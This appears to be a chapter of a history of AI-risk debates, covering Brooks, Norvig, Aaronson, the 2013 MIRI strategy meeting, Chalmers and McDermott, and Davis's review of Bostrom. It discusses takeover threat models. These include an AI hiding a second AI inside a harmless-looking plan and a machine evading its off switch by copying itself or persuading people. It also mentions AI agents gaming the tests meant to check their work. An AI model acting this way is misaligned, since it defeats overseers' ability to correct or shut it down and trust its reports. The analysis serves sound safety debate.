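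Brooks told the audience that he had not been involved with the institute before, so he had looked up what it meant by the singularity, which was the creation of an intelligence greater than people's. He expected this to happen. The science fiction blogger goatchurch (2007) quoted him in *The Panasonic Professor* as saying, "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'." But Brooks disliked how people imagine it. He said that Hollywood adds one new thing to the world as it is, but that everything else would also have changed by the time general AI appeared. Brain implants might have blurred the line between people and machines so much that nobody noticed a turning point.

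This is a reasonable objection to the idea of one machine suddenly overtaking an unprepared world, but it doesn't address what goals such a machine would have. After the talk, the discussion turned to a different danger, the military use of AI. Brooks said it was time to consider adding rules about robots that choose their own targets to the Geneva Conventions. A questioner then asked whether developing AI for the US government might lead to nightmare scenarios. Brooks replied that this was "in a sense nothing to do with AI", since scientists had worked for military patrons since Leonardo da Vinci.

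In a talk about how to judge technological change, Norvig described searching Google Scholar for papers containing "AI" and "unlike previous". He found that claims of a breakthrough looked much the same from 1968 onwards. According to Singularity News' account of the talk, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), he took this as a sign that AI was not on the verge of a major discovery. This is weak evidence, because researchers would probably describe their work as new in the same words whether or not a breakthrough was close. Norvig also listed what general AI would need, including a way to combine logic with probability and efficient learning from large amounts of data. He expected people to look back one day and notice a big change, but he did not expect a "big bang".

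Norvig also questioned whether progress was accelerating at all. He said that world economic output and life expectancy had both grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. Kurzweil, who took part by video link, answered that his claim was mostly about information technology, and that economic statistics don't capture how much better products have become. Their exchange concerned Kurzweil's belief in accelerating progress. At the same Summit, Yudkowsky distinguished this belief from Good's intelligence explosion and said that neither required the other. Steady economic growth before 2007 is weak evidence about what would happen once a machine could redesign itself.

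Omohundro also presented the risk thinkers' case there, with his argument about AI drives. Bailey reported it at length but mentioned no response from Norvig or Brooks. After Norvig's talk, Brooks asked him whether anything surprising had emerged from Google's huge systems.

Other mainstream researchers came to later Summits but did not always discuss risk. Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke in 2009 about digitising creativity, and The New Atlantis found his talk "lively and engaging, if silly". Private conversation may have been more useful. One person who talked to Norvig at the 2012 Summit recalled him saying that good outcomes from general AI could be hard to achieve, but that such AI was probably a few centuries away.

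### Yudkowsky and Aaronson in 2009

Scott Aaronson, then an assistant professor at MIT, also thought that superintelligence was possible but remote. In 2009, he and Yudkowsky recorded a conversation for the video site Bloggingheads, which volunteers transcribed as MIRI's *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*.

Yudkowsky opened by asking whether it was obvious that people would build a self-improving AI in the "not-too-distant future". Aaronson said that only the date was in doubt. Yudkowsky meant decades, but Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. Researchers in the 1960s had supposedly considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate, but had since discovered that they were competing with a billion years of evolution.

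Aaronson explained that his uncertainty was "in the exponent": the wait might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who really gave every order of magnitude the same probability should expect AI to take about as long again as it had taken so far. Counting from the Dartmouth project, that meant another 50 or 60 years. Aaronson said he did not hold that view literally, and that no such distribution exists. (Equal probabilities over an unlimited range cannot add up to 1.)

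Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson found intelligence extremely hard and had picked 5,000 years because it sounded equally impressive, rather than estimating it. "I think that's basically correct," Aaronson said. He had given a number because he liked to play games and Yudkowsky had asked for one. Few sceptics in these exchanges conceded so much about their own forecasts. But Yudkowsky did not offer a better method for his own figure, and he admitted that the question was "very much a battle of the priors", meaning that each man's starting assumptions largely determined his answer.

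Aaronson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much warning people would get. Aaronson said that if nine people in a basement could produce a superintelligence, he had no intuition ruling it out within 20 years. But he doubted it would happen that way, because most technology comes from a worldwide effort, with rare exceptions such as the Manhattan Project. He expected AI to reach the level of an ant and then a frog first, while Yudkowsky thought it had already passed the level of an ant.

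There was much less disagreement about goals. Aaronson described the paperclip example accurately and agreed that an AI could, without any malice, have goals unrelated to what people want. He had just attended a workshop in the Azores where participants tried to invent their own theory of Friendly AI. One idea, which he offered as a joke, was to make the machine feel guilty. The other was to make it relate to people as people relate to their genes, which aren't intelligent but still push intelligent people towards food and sex.

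Yudkowsky regarded genes as a perfect example of losing control, because people have no direct desire to copy their DNA. He said he would happily leave his own behind if he could keep his mind and values. He also asked why designers who could make one desire permanent would have to accept many others appearing from nowhere. Aaronson pointed out that people have desires that evolution did not select for, such as a love of higher mathematics. Yudkowsky compared that to ice cream, an exaggerated version of something people evolved to enjoy. They then moved on to quantum mechanics.

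In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologised to his readers in case he and Yudkowsky had agreed too much. Several readers found Yudkowsky pushy. Aaronson said this had sometimes bothered him too, but it was no reason to ignore what Yudkowsky was saying. He wrote that obsession was the sensible response for someone who believed that the singularity was near and that people could still influence it.

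### The 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy

The longest record of critics questioning MIRI in person comes from a meeting on 27 October 2013. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting. He said that he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser came to answer their questions.

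Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. None of the critics had an established career in AI, and MIRI (2014) introduced them as fellow members of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They were far more sympathetic to MIRI than a typical AI professor would have been. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is 62 pages long.

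### Present systems or theory

Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs. When engineers need guarantees, as they do for an autopilot, they design the whole system differently. Yudkowsky agreed. He thought people might reuse parts of such a kluge in a friendly AI, but they probably couldn't add friendliness to the finished system.

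Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did, the later in a system's development they could apply it. Building safety in from the start would need the least research, but MIRI would have to persuade many more people to do it.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky to suppose that Google, within 10 or 20 years, built a vision system as good as the human brain's, using statistical methods that nobody could fully interpret. Would it be unsafe to put that into a friendly AI? Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with it if the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was worried about software that chose actions, especially changes to the machine's own code, where one error could permanently alter its purpose. Amodei had expected a broader claim, because he had understood Yudkowsky to want safety at the very lowest level.

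They disagreed more about testing. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust, and doubted that logic-based approaches would scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted statistics only under the conditions of the test. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would accept that the next draw from it had less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. But he thought that once a machine became superintelligent, testing it would be like drawing from a different barrel, so the earlier results would not give the same assurance.

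Yudkowsky returned to his example of the smiley faces, now with an AI that passes every test because, at first, it can get smiles only by making people happy. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought it had a brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI "totally understood the difference" and that the programmers had misunderstood. He and Hibbard had emailed for days in 2006 about much the same confusion, but here he could correct it in one sentence. Steinhardt and Amodei still found this kind of failure implausible, because they thought a machine that handled change so badly would break down long before it became dangerous.

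Yudkowsky replied that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals. A machine that thinks things fall upwards makes wrong predictions, so it either corrects itself or stops working. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, no prediction fails as a result, and the other nine-tenths give it no reason to fix them. This is a strong answer to Amodei's suggestion that most world-ending AIs would make some disabling mistake first. It shows that a competent machine can have bad goals, but it doesn't settle whether the machine's developers would notice them in time.

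Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems were extremely hard, so he wanted to postpone them until people had better tools and more advanced AI to study and to help. He imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that people might ask such a tool for a cure for malaria and receive plans for a protein laboratory with the seed of another AI hidden inside under a harmless label. Amodei thought that tools for displaying the machine's reasoning would expose the hidden part, because the machine's predictions with and without it would eventually diverge.

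Yudkowsky accepted that if friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to understand than he expected. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about what the field's history suggested. Yudkowsky thought researchers first looked for methods that worked, and tried to understand them afterwards only if that was easy. Steinhardt thought finding methods and understanding them went together, since people have to debug their programs.

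During this argument Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had "lost". Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks were easier to inspect than the old ones, and Steinhardt agreed. Yudkowsky's first remark still showed a surprising gap in knowledge for someone forecasting how AI would develop. Less than two years later, Google's neural network had outperformed people on ImageNet.

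### Which academics to approach, and how

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory. He thought academics' only important weakness was that they rarely chose problems by how much they mattered, and that they would do good work if MIRI could get them interested.

Yudkowsky suspected that academics lacked several other things as well. He said that people in computer security attack their own designs, but people who proposed ways of making AI friendly almost never did. Steinhardt replied that his adviser constantly yelled at him for not criticising his own ideas enough. Karnofsky pointed out that people say foolish things about any subject before it becomes a serious field. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because Yudkowsky's only evidence about academics' abilities came from a subject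 that hardly any of them had studied, and whether they should study it was the matter in dispute.

Steinhardt also told Yudkowsky that he was being uncharitable. Several times that day, Yudkowsky had attributed a ridiculous statement to someone that turned out to be less ridiculous when they looked it up. Karnofsky, for example, had explicitly said he was not proposing his Google Maps idea as a safe design. "I find those kinds of disclaimers fundamentally unconvincing," Yudkowsky said.

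The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, because he thought of much of his daily work as engaging academia. Yudkowsky had also just lectured at MIT, and Aaronson had told his readers about the visit in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*. The critics' main objection turned out to be MIRI's choice of academics. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend less effort on mathematicians and more on people who worked on AI, such as Steinhardt's colleagues. Muehlhauser added that anything MIRI published about building a friendly AI might help someone else build an unfriendly one.

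They also disagreed about how to present problems. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve most of a problem before anyone else would take it up. Steinhardt partly agreed with Yudkowsky, because he thought many researchers would take up a mostly solved problem to get an easy publication.

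MIRI's main example was the Löbian obstacle. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a formal system generally can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, so a machine that requires proof before rewriting itself has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky said that this might not be an obstacle to real AI, but he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say this several times but had still assumed that MIRI thought the problem had to be solved. He admitted that he had only skimmed the relevant paper.

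The transcript ends with an attempt to define a problem together. Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying machine that had no reason to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt suspected that existing techniques could do this. He suggested a program that reads a signal every thousand steps and must stop when the signal is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this described the computer rather than the mind running on it, and that the mind could build itself another computer. Steinhardt then proposed a machine that pursues its goal as well as it can while always obeying the signal. Yudkowsky asked whether it would put a hand in the way if it saw someone reaching for the button. Steinhardt said yes, and Yudkowsky replied, "OK, solve that problem."

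By then Steinhardt understood the problem and agreed that it was real. He still thought it was too early to work on it, because solving it would first require progress on several other problems, such as how to describe a machine that is part of the world it reasons about.

Both sides approved a list of their remaining disagreements, which MIRI published in January 2014. Steinhardt wrote the first draft, and when Yudkowsky thought it misrepresented him, his own wording was added beside Steinhardt's. Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser again that month and suggested, in notes also published by MIRI (2014), that MIRI's culture and way of communicating put researchers off more than the difficulty of its arguments did. He said he would start with the growing use of autonomous systems and the harm that badly engineered ones cause. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but some people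 had not been excited by it.

### The June 2015 debate

On 30 June 2015, five months after the Puerto Rico conference, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a public debate. ITIF advertised it in *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015) with a list of that year's films about evil machines. The speakers were Stuart Russell, MIRI's new director Nate Soares, the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson (Krakovna, 2015, *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*).

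Soares said that AI could be catastrophic if people handled it badly, but he placed himself on "both sides" of the debate because he also expected great benefits. Computerworld reported that he expected superhuman AI to arrive in five to 150 years. Russell argued that it would be hard to give machines the right values, partly because people disagree about what those are.

Veloso answered that current systems were very limited. She said that robots that played football well in 2050 would know nothing else and would not even be able to scramble eggs. In the same report, CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff*, Atkinson predicted "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality" for a very long time. Veloso was right about the robots of 2015, but Russell was asking what would happen if researchers succeeded in building something more general. Atkinson's point would be a good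 reply to the fear that machines would develop wills of their own, but Omohundro's chess robot did not need a will of its own to resist being unplugged.

Although the panellists were in the same room, they answered each other's arguments less often than Yudkowsky and Hibbard had by email. Aaronson and Steinhardt had made more progress because they had time to ask Yudkowsky what he meant and to try again when he rejected an answer. Five people addressing an audience had less opportunity for that. Atkinson was also thinking about the press, and warned that some reporters and policymakers would seize on any expert's concern as a sign of a robot apocalypse.

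Russell and Atkinson agreed more about what to do. Russell wanted research to continue but to change direction if it was leading somewhere bad. Atkinson accepted that people should turn back if the risk was too high, according to CIO's *The Terminator question*. ITIF (2015) reported that he also wanted work on safety precautions to begin immediately.

Some of that work already had funding. Elon Musk had given $7 million that week to researchers studying the risks of AI, as FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* noted, and both Russell and Veloso had grants from the Future of Life Institute. In 2013 Steinhardt had not known of anyone working on how an AI should acquire the right goals, and Yudkowsky had predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Karnofsky and Amodei had told him it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety. They were closer to being right,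 although this progress had depended on Musk's money.

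## Book reviews and journal articles by AI researchers

In 2009 Hanson urged Yudkowsky to publish in academic venues. A few AI researchers addressed the risk argument in such venues, where they had far more time than a debate panellist to check what the other side had written. They seldom wrote twice, so an exchange tended to end after one objection and one reply.

### Friendly AI in the standard textbook

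The risk thinkers probably found their largest academic readership through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used the textbook. In 2009, Yudkowsky told Hanson that the AAAI panellists had "no idea" he existed. The textbook's third edition, published that year, described both Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter and Omohundro's work.

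Russell and Norvig listed six risks of developing AI. They gave a paragraph or two each to lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, people losing their sense of being unique, harmful uses and a loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. They asked whether AI was more dangerous than ordinary software, and considered three ways it could go wrong. First, a system might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. Second, its designers might choose the wrong utility function. For example, a machine told to minimise human suffering could decide to kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Third, a system that learns might develop behaviour that nobody intended, which they thought was the most serious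 danger and the only one unique to AI. In discussing it, they quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, including his proviso that the machine be docile. One LessWrong reader had never seen the proviso before, and found that the Singularity Summit's website left it out.

Russell and Norvig's account of Yudkowsky was sympathetic but slightly inaccurate. They wrote that he wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start while expecting their own designs to be flawed, and concluded that the challenge was "mechanism design", under "a system of checks and balances". Mechanism design means writing rules for several parties with their own interests, such as bidders at an auction, but Yudkowsky planned to get the goals of a single machine right. A LessWrong reader suspected that Russell and Norvig had either misread him or disagreed without saying so.

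Russell and Norvig also explained why giving a machine fixed goals would be a mistake. A machine given the morals of 1800, for example, would still be fighting for them today. But a machine that could revise its own goals might reason that people kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and that it could kill people because human brains are primitive compared with its own. They ended with Omohundro's chess program and a similar example from Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

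This was a survey of other people's ideas and is weak evidence that the profession shared them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalled that the textbook's first edition, in 1995, had ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusions. By the third edition, he wrote, the people who worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He became convinced only by 2013 that the question belonged in the mainstream. That year he organised a panel on the effects of AI at IJCAI, with Anders Sandberg of FHI among the speakers. By the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig discussed the alignment problem (how to give machines the goals people really want) in their introduction and in their own voice, as a LessWrong member pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*.

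### McDermott's reply to Chalmers

David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and turned his talk into a long paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal then ran 26 commentaries on it. Chalmers counted eight of the commentators as AI researchers. By his classification, six thought an intelligence explosion likely or at least discussed it sympathetically, and two rejected it outright. The eight included Kurzweil, Goertzel and Schmidhuber, so they were hardly typical of the field.

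Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, was the more thorough of the two sceptics. McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, began with a mathematical objection to the step from AI+ (more capable than people) to AI++ (far more capable again). He pointed out that improvements can continue forever and still add up to a limited total. If the first gain is 1 and each later gain is half the one before, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) never passes 2.

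Chalmers replied to all his commentators later in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He had defined the series so that each machine exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount, δ. After n generations the total gain is at least nδ, which has no upper limit. The argument's logic therefore holds, but McDermott's doubt still applies to one of its premises, because it has to be shown that each machine can design another that is better by δ. Chalmers agreed that this premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, was the crucial one, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it.

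McDermott also attacked the idea of an "extendible method", Chalmers's term for a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott said no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument needed only a small extension, to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent machines to find new methods.

In a follow-up, *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) argued that no extendible methods exist unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The question is still open, but most computer scientists think they can't. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon responded in their chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*. Muehlhauser had offered the chapter to LessWrong readers for comment in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. They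 said McDermott's definition demanded too much because it required each improved program to solve every problem up to some growing size in a class of very hard puzzles. People can't do that either, and an intelligence explosion would require only that machines vastly outperform people. Muehlhauser sent McDermott the passage and reported that McDermott agreed with it. Few AI researchers in these exchanges conceded a technical point to the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the passage did not address McDermott's other objections and referred readers to Chalmers for those.

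Chalmers argued that even if machines could not think much better than people, they could be faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project had achieved in five years. But the project also had to build enormous plants to separate uranium and make plutonium, and thinking faster would not make it possible to build those in a second.

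Chalmers reported a cleverer challenge from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who adapted Good's argument to education. If people trained a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, it would also be better at training teachers. The superteacher could then train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and human brains limit how good a teacher can become. Chalmers thought a defender could argue that designing AI differs from teaching on both counts, but he admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible.

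McDermott thought people would do better to worry about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, perhaps a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions to work on the environment.

### Davis's review of *Superintelligence*

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who worked on giving machines common sense, wrote a four-page review of Bostrom's book for *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's leading journals. In the review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the first three chapters the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought the rest of the book, on dangers and strategies, had serious flaws. He thanked Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, among others,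 for "helpful feedback and enlightening discussions", so he had discussed his criticism with the other side before publishing it.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied on 6 February 2015 in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called Davis's review "one of the more substantive critiques" of MIRI's core assumptions that he had seen, but complained that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. Such complaints were common. Brundage wrote in another review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound". But shortly before Bensinger's reply, someone with very little connection to MIRI or FHI had found no significant misrepresentation in Davis's review, in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*.

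### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Davis's first objection was that Bostrom treated intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value, like height. Bostrom had written an equation for it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly.

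Davis expected Bostrom to say that treating intelligence as a single quantity was a simplification, but he objected that Bostrom's conclusion depended on it. Without that simplification, Davis thought, there was much less reason to expect AI to move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

Bensinger showed that Bostrom did not believe in the simplification. Bostrom had described his equations as "intended for illustration only", and had written that if a future AI somehow had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. Bostrom also did not say that intelligence could be infinite, though Davis had hedged on this point in a footnote saying that the only limits were cosmological ones, such as the size of the universe. Bensinger preferred Chalmers's version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with programming ability. In this version, a system that programs better than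 people can write one that programs better still, and if programming ability goes along with other kinds of reasoning, those should improve too.

Davis's objection applies to this "if", because a machine might become a superb programmer and remain poor at physics or persuasion. Bensinger listed five questions that he thought mattered more than whether intelligence was a single quantity. One was whether rapid gains in programming would spread to other abilities or leave them far behind, but he did not answer it. He said that Bostrom considered a fast or moderately fast explosion likely and, correctly, that this view did not presuppose a single scale. But he gave little reason to expect that speed without one.

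The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum conceded more, granting that intelligence has many components, that each could have its own recalcitrance, and that Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger if he had modelled them separately. The writer still expected a fast explosion unless every component that helped the machine improve itself ran into an obstacle. That is a reasonable guess, but one component could hold up the others if they all depended on it.

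### Elephants, mice and power

Davis next questioned whether more intelligence brings a matching increase in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made people masters of the planet. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had given the animals involved no such power. Bostrom expected the gap between a superintelligence and people to resemble the gap between people and mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but little control over how mice live.

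The example of elephants and mice is hard to interpret. It shows that a bigger brain does not bring control over smaller-brained animals, which counts against anyone who equates intelligence with brain size. But Bostrom was interested in abilities such as planning, research and persuasion, and elephants are not obviously much better than mice at, for example, inventing traps. Bensinger answered that Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future. He recognised that more intelligence, defined this way, brings more power almost automatically, but the definition can't show that a self-improving machine would acquire this ability.

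Bensinger also argued that the elephant and the mouse were too alike to be a useful guide. Bostrom had pointed out that a machine can copy itself, edit its own code, share memories and run on much faster hardware, which are advantages no animal has over another. Any of these would have been hard to evolve, so their absence from nature is weak evidence about whether engineers can produce them.

They had a similar dispute over differences in human intelligence. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, had observed that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, and inferred that AI would pass quickly from the idiot's level to Einstein's. Davis accepted the observation but not the inference. He argued that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, so that last stretch could be slow.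 Bensinger answered that if one random shuffling of genes could produce an Einstein, deliberate engineering should be able to do much more. This is a decent reason to expect machines to surpass Einstein eventually, but it doesn't address Davis's question of how long it would take.

Davis exaggerated most when he wrote that Bostrom assumed "virtual omnipotence". Bensinger pointed out that people are far from omnipotent and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. An AI would need only a similar advantage. Davis had some excuse, because Bostrom had written that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Those are large powers to expect from thinking, and Davis reasonably wanted to know how a machine would get them if eight billion people resisted.

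### What speed is worth

Bostrom thought that making a machine with human-level intelligence faster and bigger could produce a superintelligence. Davis objected that "all that running faster does is to save you time": if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do everything B can, given ten times as long.

This is logically correct, but Bensinger answered that saving time matters enormously when the numbers are large. Bostrom had argued that a machine at least a million times faster than the brain was physically possible, since signals can travel a million times faster than they do along nerves, and transistors already switch over a million times faster than neurons fire. At that speed, one hour would contain a million hours of thought, which Bensinger rounded to 115 years. He calculated about 2,700 years of progress in a day and 250,000 in three months. Waiting, as Davis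 suggested, would not be an option for anyone competing with such a machine. The forum writer compared the speed-up to a potion that made one company's employees work ten times faster, and expected the company to take over the world unless a rival got the recipe.

These figures measure only the speed of thought, so Bensinger was too quick to call them years of "intellectual progress". Cells divide, chemicals react and builders pour concrete at their usual speed however fast a scientist thinks. The table shows how long a research project that now takes ten years would take if thought were a million times faster, depending on how much of those ten years is spent waiting for such processes.

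| Share of the ten years spent waiting | Time needed with thought a million times faster |
|---|---|
| None | About 5 minutes |
| 1 per cent | About 5 weeks |
| 10 per cent | 1 year |
| 50 per cent | 5 years |

If half the work is waiting, thinking a million times faster only doubles the overall speed. A fast thinker would also choose its experiments better and run more of them at once, so the delay would probably be shorter than the table suggests. Bensinger's figures are a better guide to work that involves little waiting, such as pure mathematics or programming, and improving an AI is partly programming.

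Bensinger acknowledged this problem in a footnote. He wrote that if a discovery depended on building a huge particle accelerator, the construction might matter more than the machine's speed, and people could more easily monitor and regulate what the machine was doing. He added that nobody should gamble on such obstacles. Michael Littman had made the same objection to Alexander Kruel in 2011, and it deserved more than a footnote, because the case for a takeover in days rather than decades depends heavily on answering it. Bensinger also relied on what physics allows, which does not show how fast the first human-level machine would run.

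### Is ethics one of the easier problems?

Davis's longest argument was about ethics. Bostrom had stressed how hard it would be to define moral terms, since a definition must eventually "bottom out" in a programming language and the contents of memory registers. This reminded Davis of arguments from the 1960s that machines could never be intelligent because all they do is manipulate registers. Bostrom had also compared ethics with computer vision in difficulty. Davis noted that Bostrom expected researchers to solve vision on the way to superintelligence, and wondered why they would not solve ethics too.

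Davis thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and also to carry out the "social manipulation" that Bostrom feared, because a manipulator who seems completely amoral puts people off. Davis could not see what would be technically difficult about getting a machine that understood human morality to follow it.

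Bensinger replied that someone can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them, which is the orthogonality thesis in everyday terms. He also explained why vision and ethics differ. Researchers who built a general AI that was blind could ask it to solve vision for them, then check its progress by testing whether it recognised pictures. If they asked it to solve ethics, they would have no comparable test and would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its answer. Poor ethics, unlike poor vision, also might not make a system any less capable.

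Davis went too far in summarising Bostrom as believing that intelligence was "more or less easy". Bostrom never wrote that, and his book spends three chapters on how people might achieve intelligence. But Davis asked a fair question about what the technical difficulty was. Bensinger answered that programmers have to define good behaviour themselves before the machine is intelligent, and will make mistakes. Their safeguards must therefore already work by the time it becomes intelligent. This assumes there is no period in between when a machine understands morality well but is still too weak to resist correction.

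Language models have since provided such a period. They learned to describe human norms well without anyone defining those norms in terms of memory registers, so Davis was right that this kind of understanding would come fairly easily. But being able to describe the norms hasn't ensured that AI systems follow them. Testers have caught AI agents cheating on their tasks, for example by gaming the tests meant to check the work.

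Such models could presumably explain why cheating is wrong, so their cheating supports Bensinger's distinction between knowing a moral rule and acting on it. Cheating on a test task is far less serious than exterminating people, but good behaviour on such tasks does not show what a model would do in a situation the testers had not anticipated.

### The approval of admirable dead people

Davis suggested that the makers of a superintelligence choose a group of admirable dead people whose biographies it could read, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people had to be dead because Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate the preferences of living ones. Davis offered the rule only as a minimum standard, to prevent extermination and enslavement. He thought it was easy to explain and resembled one of the ways people learn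 morality. He conceded that applying it would require an AI that already understood a great deal, but said the same was true of everything Bostrom proposed.

Davis also rejected Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence might work out a better morality than people have. He thought this dangerous because such a machine might conclude, like the king of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that people are odious vermin and that it should replace them with something worthier. Even if the true theory of morality demanded this, he wrote, people would be entitled to resist. He would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

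Russell and Norvig had warned against nearly the same thing, describing a machine that fights to preserve the morals of 1800. Davis's rule avoids part of this criticism because it only forbids things. A machine that obeyed admired people from 1700 would have no instruction to bring back slavery. But it might well refuse to help a campaign for women's votes if most of those people would have seriously disapproved.

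Bensinger found the suggestion interesting and said Bostrom had endorsed a more general version of it, in which a machine's values refer to something fixed at a particular time. He substituted Gandhi for Davis's group and asked how programmers would define "Gandhi" and "preference" before they had an intelligent machine to help them. He warned that the rule might have "non-obvious loopholes" but did not name any. The forum writer described three possible problems. The machine might build a second AI with slightly weaker moral safeguards, which the dead might consider foolish rather than immoral. The dead would also have had no opinion on many future questions, such as whether to send tiny robots to give morphine to suffering wild animals. Finally, a machine that obeyed the rule might stand by while somebody else's less scrupulous AI took over.

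That last difficulty is the most serious, since it would remain even if the rule worked perfectly. Davis had seen a similar problem, fearing that a foolish or malicious person might create a superintelligence without any moral sense. While Bostrom was planning for superintelligence to arrive, Davis, a sceptic writing in the field's own journal, had no objection to restrictions, modelled on the biologists' Asilomar guidelines, that would stop AI research "far short of human intelligence". He did not expect these to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

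### The off switch

Davis thought that an off switch the machine could not block was "very easily done". The builders would put a device inside the robot, where the robot couldn't reach it, that would cut the power or, more dramatically, set off a small grenade when it received a signal. He thought the machine probably couldn't find out how the device worked and certainly couldn't stop it from working. He also wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control the power grid and nuclear weapons.

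Bensinger addressed this in one clause, writing that shutdown buttons would have to go along with solutions to other problems, including corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He did not explain why a grenade would not be enough without that willingness. This was his most surprising omission, because MIRI had a good answer. Yudkowsky had given Jacob Steinhardt part of it in 2013, when he objected that a machine could obey its own shutdown button while building another computer without one.

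The forum writer added that a capable machine could behave well until it had found the switch, made a copy of itself elsewhere, or become so important that no one would consider switching it off. It could also persuade people not to press the button. Davis had assumed that the robot would be in a known place and that its owners would know something was wrong. Under those conditions his plan is sound, and it would deal with many accidents.

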